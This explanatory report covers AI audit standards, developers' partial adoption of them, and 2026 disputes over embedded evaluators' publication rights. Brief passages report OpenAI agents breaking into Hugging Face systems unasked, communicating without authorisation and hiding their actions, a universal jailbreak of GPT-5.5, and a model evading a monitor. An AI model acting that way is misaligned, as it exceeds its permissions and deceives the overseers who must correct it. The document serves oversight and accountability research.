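# Third-party audit standards that AI developers decline to adopt

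## What it means for a developer to adopt or decline an outside standard

Third-party audit standards for AI are published rules on how outsiders should check the companies that build AI models. They cover, for example, how much of a company an outsider gets to see and who pays for the work. Independent evaluators, industry groups and governments have written such standards, and developers can usually choose whether to adopt them.

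The large American developers support outside checking in principle. Several signed commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit that include support for third-party model evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press. In a White House accord of 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Nvidia went further and pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A company could keep that pledge by giving a friendly consultant two days and a public login, or by letting a sceptical research group read its internal records for months. Audit standards are attempts to specify which of these counts, and developers often stop agreeing once the terms are that specific.

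### Evaluation, audit and standard

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. The model could complete the attack, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A result like that describes the model but doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety staff do what the company says they do.

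An audit is an outside party's check of a company's claims or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information. The nonprofit METR (2026) did something close to this when it reviewed Anthropic's argument in one section of a risk report. That section covered the risk of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automated research and development. METR published its review and then an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with the update.

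A standard is a published set of requirements against which people can check conduct. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for the reports that developers issue with new models, covering how to disclose the results of tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Readers can check a model report against it to see what is missing.

A standard can be a set of criteria that an auditor uses to assess a company, or a set of rules for the audit itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor's job as verifying what a company claims and measuring its systems and practices against relevant standards. It defines an evaluation as any activity that measures AI systems or the organisations behind them. Much of the friction between evaluators and developers is over rules for the audit.

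People confuse testing a model with auditing a company. After METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, some people thought it was an auditor, and METR had to explain that it had audited neither. It did all of this work under non-disclosure agreements, so the testers had no right to share their findings outside the labs. There was no formal expectation that the findings would inform the decision to release. The testers also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, they could not fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses), and they never had the version that OpenAI released.

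### Who is involved

The developers are the companies already named, plus others such as DeepSeek in China. Among the evaluators, METR studies dangerous capabilities and, more recently, the developers' own risk management. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Transluce's *Governance* records that Transluce, also a nonprofit, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025.

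The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) advocates for audits. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants frontier AI auditing to happen but does not mainly aim to do the auditing itself, though it plans to run pilots.

The developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Governments run tests and write guidance. The UK institute has an American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, has issued guidance for third-party evaluators. The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

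None of these authors is neutral. Evaluators benefit from rules that give them access to companies, while developers benefit from rules that leave them discretion. Some industries have tried to address this with a multi-stakeholder standard, which groups such as companies, governments, affected people and campaigners write together so that no one side controls it. The best-known attempt is in the dam industry.

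### What an audit standard has to settle

Any audit standard must specify who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, what the auditor may publish, and what follows from a bad result. METR's account of the early tests touches on all but the first.

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses their terms can lose the work, and the public then learns nothing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposed minimum rules for evaluators who work inside a company. Under these rules, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.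 Anthropic's first choice for such a role was the consulting firm Accenture, which already had a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools.

Refusing payment from AI companies helps make an auditor independent, but other ties can remain. METR takes no payment from AI companies, yet it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of their products give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them. Investment from a developer's rival can also matter. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, and that OpenAI later chose Goodfire as an assessor. Brundage and colleagues suggest remedies including cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that a company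 cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors without the money coming through the company under audit.

With the shallowest access, an evaluator sends prompts to a model and reads the answers. Brundage and colleagues call this black-box access and say it is typical of third-party evaluations today. Deeper access includes the model's internals, the training process, governance records and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels grade audits by how much confidence a sceptic can place in the result, and access is a large part of the grade.

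Developers reasonably worry about showing auditors sensitive documents that would also be valuable to competitors and thieves. To address this, Brundage and colleagues suggest arrangements from other industries, such as letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

Evaluators' access also depends on how much time they get. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. The GPT-5.5 tests show how such limits affect what an evaluator can conclude. The AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round the model's safeguards, after six hours of expert effort. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, so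 the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the safeguards worked.

An evaluator's publication rights determine what it may publish and what the company may block or redact. A company can give different evaluators different rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic requires some evaluators to get permission before they publish, but has given up the right to block publication by METR's embedded team.

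Hardly anyone argues for publishing everything. It is harder to settle who should judge whether a secret is legitimate. SecureBio shows its reports to developers in advance and removes confidential business information, but it does not let developers remove a result because it is bad, and it tells readers whether a redaction materially affects the conclusions. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. "We redacted a lot," wrote Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and argued that the details would have helped others to speed up. That may well be right, but the audited company was making a judgement about its own audit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is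 reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the redactions also limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

An audit can be independent, thorough and public and still change nothing, because developers choose whether to act on the findings. They sometimes do, and Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers then fixed before release. Discussing GPT-5.5, Transformer complained that a company has no obligation to listen to its evaluators.

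Compulsory audits are not enough to fix this. New York City's 2021 law mandating audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). To attach consequences to audits, Brundage and colleagues propose that company boards receive the full report, that government buyers require audits, and that a separate body oversee the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

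### Ways of not adopting

Adopting a standard means committing publicly to meet all of its requirements. A developer might meet a standard without adopting it, by giving one evaluator everything it requires but not promising the same to the next. It might also adopt the standard and then fall short. The commitment matters because outsiders can hold the company to it later. Evaluators such as SecureBio have adopted AEF-1, which binds them to disclose the conditions they worked under but does not oblige any developer to offer better conditions.

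A developer can decline a standard in four ways. The most direct is to refuse openly, as Meta did in 2025 when it announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice. This at least makes the developer's reasons public, so others can examine them.

Partial adoption means accepting some requirements and declining the rest. xAI partially adopted the same code by signing only its chapter on safety and security. Other cases are harder to label. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gave four organisations narrower access. A researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said, for example, that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards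 exist yet for embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

Two months earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's letter had listed conditions for such evaluations, including access equal to that of highly privileged employees. Still, OpenAI has a point, because the signatories themselves wrote that conditions like these should be standardised and codified, which implies that this work was unfinished. OpenAI presented its programme as support for its White House commitments, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported, and not as a response to the letter. "Partial adoption" is the closest label, though it fits only loosely.

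Substitution means following a different standard, typically one that the company or its allies wrote. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) has described how its member firms carry out third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms to decide when that is. The document is some months older than AEF-1, so it cannot have been meant as a rival, but it becomes a substitute when a developer offers it in place of an outsiders' standard. Whether the substitution is evasive depends on how the document's terms on payment, access, publication and consequences compare with those of the standard it replaces.

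Withdrawal means adopting a standard and later leaving it. Several large American banks did this in 2024 with the Equator Principles, a set of environmental and social rules for lending to big projects. A withdrawal leaves a record of conduct before and after the decision, so in principle people can see what changed.

A developer's silence about a standard should be classed separately from adoption and refusal. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying documentation did not mention any safety tests before release. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* was sharply critical, but acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run such tests without publishing the results. Likewise, a company that says nothing about a standard may be following it privately, negotiating over it, or ignoring it, or its managers may never have read it. Reporting silence as refusal would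 invent a position for the company. It would also be unfair to companies that refuse openly and give their reasons, because they would get no credit for candour.

A company's silence about a standard can be evidence of its position. That evidence is stronger when evaluators have repeatedly asked the company a direct question and received no answer than when nobody has asked. One unreturned press inquiry is very weak evidence. Some corporate codes address the problem of silence with a "comply or explain" rule, which lets a company depart from the code if it says publicly where and why.

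### The two questions

The first question about a developer that declines a standard is why. It may be concerned about secrecy, security, cost or deadlines, or it may simply want less scrutiny. The standard may also be bad. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 as too lenient about conflicts of interest, so a company could in principle reject it and still want stricter auditing.

The other question is whether a developer that has declined a standard can still credibly claim to share its aims. Such claims are common. In its reply to critics of its November programme, OpenAI said that it expected to deepen its work with the assessors and help establish best practices for the whole industry. This may be sincere, but a company that wanted the credit without the scrutiny would put out much the same statement as one that shared the critics' aims but disliked their terms. Judging the claim therefore requires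 looking at the access the company gave, the alternative it offered, and what it let evaluators publish when the findings were bad.

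## The evaluators' own standards and how developers have responded

In December 2025 a group of evaluators published AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which sets out the terms on which they thought outsiders should test AI models. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their results. Transluce's invitation to the public launch of the AI Evaluator Forum in San Diego advertised AEF-1 as "a new standard for independent evaluations" and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, AVERI and the RAND Corporation, among others.

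AEF-1 binds the evaluators that adopt it, not developers, although only developers can meet some of its conditions, such as providing access to a model without its safety filters. It therefore puts pressure on developers indirectly, through evaluators, who are supposed to say publicly when a company gives them too little access.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1's central clause on independence reads, "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." This doesn't rule out payment by the system provider, meaning the developer. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1 and has adopted it, asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. It discloses the funding either way and never accepts money that depends on the results.

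Another clause requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including any stake that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator. One question on the checklist is whether any staff on the evaluation simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman objects to the word "simultaneously" because someone who left the company last month, or who is waiting on a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well, and PNAS goes back 48 months. Bak-Coleman also points out that the clause on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator of Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any stake OpenAI held. American heart associations are stricter when they write medical guidelines, letting a panel member with ties to a competing drug maker join the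 discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

These gaps look easy to close with a few more checklist questions, but Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and disclosing that hope doesn't remove the incentive. Better rules for evaluators won't solve this problem as long as developers choose their own evaluators.

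SecureBio applies AEF-1's access standard by testing versions of a model as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also requests versions without safety filters or safety training, to learn what the model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. It discloses which versions it had, and says in its public report if its access was too limited to judge some aspect of capability or safety. AEF-1 therefore appears not to require a fixed depth of access from every developer.

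Under the transparency standards, evaluators keep control of their methods, analysis and write-up. They publish which tests they ran, which tools and settings they used, the results, and how long they had access to the model. They may withhold protected intellectual property and information that would help someone cause harm.

AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluators' work but can't guarantee that their tests are good. SecureBio has its own practices for improving test quality, such as keeping some questions entirely private and checking whether models do suspiciously better on the ones it has shared. Even careful tests may not generalise. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the settings tested.

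### METR's reports against AEF-1

METR published its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The report included an AEF-1 checklist, and the AI Evaluator Forum cited it that September as an example of early adoption.

METR fairly comfortably satisfies the clause on control because it is funded by donations. It acknowledges free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, its partners in pilot risk assessments. This is a benefit in kind, but it falls far short of financial control.

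The checklist failed readers on conflicts of interest. One person credited in the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, whose systems the report evaluated. Bak-Coleman found no mention of this in the checklist, and the question as worded did not require it. The same thing happened in METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job and the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No". Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required.

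The November assessment is also a difficult case for the clauses on access and transparency, because Anthropic showed METR a great deal and then redacted much of the result. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR had access to the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR called the access unprecedented. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's researchers had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". If that's right, METR had the analytic autonomy that AEF-1 requires.

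The redactions fit the exceptions in AEF-1, at least as SecureBio applies them, since McCandlish called the details both commercially sensitive and useful to other developers. As the standard requires, METR also told readers that the redactions had limited its report. So an assessment can apparently satisfy AEF-1 on redaction by disclosing such limits and still leave outsiders unable to check an important number.

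By taking part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted an evaluator that reports against AEF-1, but that is not the same as adopting the standard. The AI Evaluator Forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters, and all three are evaluators. No developer appears to have publicly adopted or refused AEF-1.

This silence is weak evidence of anything, since the text is addressed to evaluators and a developer could reasonably think it had nothing to sign. The open letter of September 2026 came closer to a direct request. It called on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators and cited AEF-1 as an example of terms for companies and evaluators to standardise. OpenAI's remark two months later that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations may be the closest thing to a reply, though it concerned embedding, while AEF-1 covers third-party evaluations in general.

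### How much access developers gave

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index, has compared how eight developers let outsiders test a model before release. Its data date from November 2025, a month before AEF-1 came out, so they show the practices the evaluators were trying to improve. Much of the information came from the companies' own survey answers.

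| Developer and model | Outside evaluators | Access | Evaluators' right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early versions of the model | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR, SecureBio and Apollo Research | Two to three weeks at most; some had versions without filters or safety training | With prior approval for tests before release; freely for independent tests of the released model |
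| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | Three to five weeks at most; safety filters off | None stated; Google staff wrote the reports internally |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | More than five weeks at most; a version without filters or safety training | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | A version without filters or safety training; no limit on queries | Freely, after release |
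| Meta, Llama 4 | No information | No information | No information |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No information | No information | No information |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No information | No information | No information |

On paper, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai offered evaluators the most generous terms. xAI gave the longest access of any company in the table, and Z.ai let evaluators publish without its approval. But xAI named no evaluators, so outsiders can't ask them whether its description is accurate. Z.ai named one evaluator, a subordinate body of a Chinese government ministry, which examined "general safety issues". OpenAI's terms look less generous, but outsiders can check more of them because OpenAI named its evaluators and METR published its own full report.

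Google's arrangement would be difficult for an evaluator that had adopted AEF-1, because the evaluator would want control of the analysis and probably a report in its own name. Google paid the testers for their time, and they chose their own methods, but Google's experts then rated how severe the problems were and wrote the reports.

OpenAI's external tests of GPT-5 finished after it had deployed the model widely inside the company, so they could inform the public release but not the decision to let staff use it. xAI and Z.ai both reported that their outside testing finished before broad internal use.

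The three empty rows reflect missing information, so Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba may still have done outside testing. Meta's row also dates from before the company took part in METR's exercise.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An evaluator that follows AEF-1 tells readers how much it saw, but they still have to judge how much confidence that justifies. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 are meant to help. The levels differ in what the auditor sees, how long the work takes, and how far the auditor has to trust the company.

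The levels are meant to reduce what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which accurate findings about the thing an audit examined lead to wrong conclusions about the company. An auditor might test a well-behaved public model while the company runs a riskier one internally, or the company might change the safety filters a week after the test. A company can also guard its public product carefully but poorly protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft, and stolen weights would work without any of the safeguards.

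AAL-1 is an audit of a single system that lasts from a few weeks to a few months. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, and switch off the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The company also supplies some internal documents and lets the auditor interview a few key staff. This is enough to find dangerous capabilities that show up under ordinary testing, or obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value, so the audit can't detect concealment. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and they concede that some other fields wouldn't count it as an audit.

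An AAL-2 audit takes months and extends to the company's practices. The auditor gets a partial view of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, and records of how the company made decisions and handled incidents. It can read the company's unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. It repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the public is using. It could conclude, for example, that the company followed its own release rule for a particular model. The audit would expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it could miss a sophisticated fraud or problems in areas the auditor didn't sample. The estimated cost is $1 million or more.

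An AAL-3 audit lasts for years and gives the auditor full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. The auditor monitors the company continuously, including its use of computing power, and could conclude that there had been no secret training run above an agreed size. Someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Even so, a reader who thinks the company would take any chance to cheat shouldn't rely on the result when the stakes are very high.

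AAL-4 is meant for that reader. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control and think it might one day be used to verify a US-China agreement on AI safety. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and keep logs that nobody could secretly alter. This could expose deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, but not an entirely new method of evasion. Each of the top two levels might cost several million dollars a year.

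Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be practicable by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible, but they tentatively expected AAL-3 to be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Under this scheme, if a company withholds something without adequate justification, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do. There should also be a fair process for settling disputes. Drawing an adverse inference is considerably tougher than noting insufficient access in the report, as an AEF-1 evaluator does.

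To fully adopt the levels, a developer would have to promise audits at a stated level. Companies have so far done something closer to individual audits. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's November 2026 assessment went further, and its staff interviews and 11 weeks of internal data resemble AAL-2. But METR mainly measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, while an AAL-2 audit would also check whether the company followed its safety procedures.

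### STREAM and the reporting of results

STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, covers the last stage, in which a developer tells the public what the tests found. Readers should be able to learn what each test measured, how the developer ran it, and how the result affected the developer's decisions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts while writing it, including some from frontier AI companies, though being consulted doesn't mean that they endorsed the standard.

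STREAM is addressed to developers, so it is easier to check their conduct against it than against AEF-1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked the reports on three models against STREAM. OpenAI's report on o3 fully or partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one biology test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. Developers sometimes reported the same test in different ways, which makes their models hard to compare.

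All three models came out in the first half of 2025, before STREAM was published that summer, so their low scores don't show that the companies refused to follow it. The points they did score don't show partial adoption either, since the companies had promised nothing. A fairer test would use reports published after STREAM, when developers could have read the criteria and chosen whether to follow them.

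## The dispute over what embedded evaluators may publish

AEF-1 calls for evaluators to tell readers how much they could see. That works reasonably well when an evaluator tests a model from outside for a few weeks, because it learns little that the company needs to hide. An evaluator embedded in the company for months learns far more, much of which the company will consider secret. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to embed evaluators, then negotiated with them for weeks over who would decide what the public could read.

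### The promises of September 2026

Both promises followed an incident at OpenAI. Over the summer, agents (AI systems that work on long tasks by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the software company Hugging Face without being asked to. They also communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI let two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records of the incident, and they published a report in August.

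On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called on the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to a first step it could take alone, giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. He called the access "permanent" in a post that The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) reproduced.

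As part of his case, Amodei admitted a problem with Anthropic's own reporting. The company publishes hundreds of pages on its models and their risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in his essay, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). Bringing in outsiders solves that problem only if they decide what to include. Amodei said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express.

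Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings, but that labs could still protect sensitive information. It also said that labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest.

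Neither company had promised that evaluators could publish the evidence for their findings. METR had already worked under terms that treated evidence and conclusions differently. For its Frontier Risk Report in May, METR wrote that the four participating companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed "but had no editorial control". Under such terms, an evaluator can state its conclusion freely but may be unable to show readers the reasons for it. Most of the argument that autumn was about how much evidence a company could remove before it was in effect editing the conclusion.

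Later in September, Anthropic picked Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. The two had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report. The White House accord, signed at the end of the month, included independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

The evaluators' own open letter did specify this. By mid-October more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Besides the conditions on ownership, payment and access described earlier, the signatories wanted evaluators to have independent control of their findings and protection from retaliation.

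### What the companies asked for

On October 13 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The sources said both companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. The companies were worried that people working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion also included having company employees observe the embedded team as it worked and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

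Reuters published no draft terms, and its anonymous sources may have had an interest in pressuring the companies. But neither company denied the report outright. Anthropic said that the description did not accurately characterise *all* of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

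Anthropic confirmed that it wanted a veto in some cases, and OpenAI that it wanted to redact. It is unclear what either company had asked of established evaluators such as METR in early October. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by October 8.

Technology companies routinely bar contractors from sharing confidential information, and Reuters saw a contract between an AI lab and an evaluator with a clause of this kind. But the same facts can be commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk. For example, the METR assessment that Anthropic heavily redacted in November examined how quickly the company's models were improving its own research. An evaluator who can't publish has mostly failed at the job, which isn't true of a contractor repairing a payroll system.

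Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a science envoy for AI under the Biden administration, thought evaluators would feel pressure even if labs had no formal veto. She told Reuters that without agreed standards, labs control the access evaluators depend on, and evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for it.

### METR's proposal and Anthropic's three tiers

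On October 14, the day after the Reuters report, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and transparency about redactions and limits on access. Companies could still redact, but METR wanted readers to know when they had.

Anthropic announced its own terms on October 15. Six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and other evaluators would get less, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic said it was developing three tiers.

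| Tier | Access | Approval before publication | Redaction | Evaluator's right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrowly scoped investigations | Required | No separate rule reported; Anthropic can withhold approval | None reported |
| Second (no evaluator named) | More information than in the first tier | Not required | Anthropic may redact | May challenge redactions publicly |
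| Third (METR) | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Not required; Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions | May question redactions publicly without revealing what they conceal |

METR got much of what it had proposed. It said that its report would openly describe the limits of its work, including scope and access, and it can tell readers when it thinks a redaction is unjustified. It is less clear whether Anthropic accepted the rest. NDTV did not report a publication deadline or a promise that staff interviews would be private, although METR interviewed employees for its November assessment.

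Anthropic only partly met the conditions set by the open letter's signatories. It accepted independent control of findings for METR, subject to redaction. The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees. Anthropic offered roughly the same access as its risk assessment teams, excluding legal advice, customers' data and the model's architecture. A company has clear reasons to withhold the first two. Excluding the architecture could matter more, because some design choices affect how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, which is one of the things an evaluator might most want to check.

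Anthropic did not adopt the letter's condition on business ties, since it kept Faculty despite its other arrangement with Accenture. NDTV's account of the announcement does not mention protection from retaliation, so Anthropic's position on that is unknown.

The lowest tier is the furthest from what Amodei had promised in September, since evaluators there can publish only with permission. Anthropic says it needs time to build a working relationship, which is reasonable as a temporary arrangement but creates an awkward incentive. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and was now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August one. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after that review, so SecureBio has to assess Anthropic while hoping to get them. SecureBio's policy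 of refusing to let developers remove bad results may protect readers, because it could decline to publish a report that Anthropic had weakened, but the public would then probably learn nothing from the review.

### What editing and redaction did in two cases

The August report on the Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of how an evaluator and a company agree on a text. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the work stretched to six days over three visits because the researchers noticed gaps in the data. OpenAI didn't supply more complete transcripts of the agents' actions until the last visit, so on the original schedule the researchers would have written their report from incomplete records.

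OpenAI then redacted non-public information and gave feedback on the draft. METR and Redwood said they changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but cut nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They defended the findings and spoke well of the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

Changes to emphasis are hard to judge. A company can often correct a misleading emphasis in good faith, since its staff know the systems better than a visitor does. But emphasis also determines much of what a reader takes from a report, especially a reader who only sees the summary. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, besides accuracy, the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. OpenAI had not required them to consider this risk. They were weighing future access, which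 is the problem Bak-Coleman raised about AEF-1.

Even so, the report did not obviously help OpenAI. Amodei linked to it when he described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" and argued that a more capable group with the same tendencies could cause catastrophic damage. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident.

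The other case is METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, which METR's *Updates* lists as published on October 20. The review covered the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi summarized the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

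METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since describing how a model evaded a monitor could help someone else do the same. But the omission made the company look better than it should have, and readers know this only because METR was able to point it out. They still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is, or whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the examples.

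This is probably the best evidence so far that a right to comment on withheld material is worth having. That right is much weaker than a right to publish, but here it changed what an outsider should believe about Anthropic.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, while the companies were still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety and had taken part in outside work on the Hugging Face incident or in wider calls for caution.

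Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believed the company had really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that remaining staff would conclude that raising concerns or working closely with outside groups could get them fired.

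OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, calling this a "significant breach of trust". It denied having dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns and said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, but did not explain publicly what else had happened. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi sympathised mostly with the researchers but accepted that a company can have legal and ethical reasons not to say why it dismissed someone.

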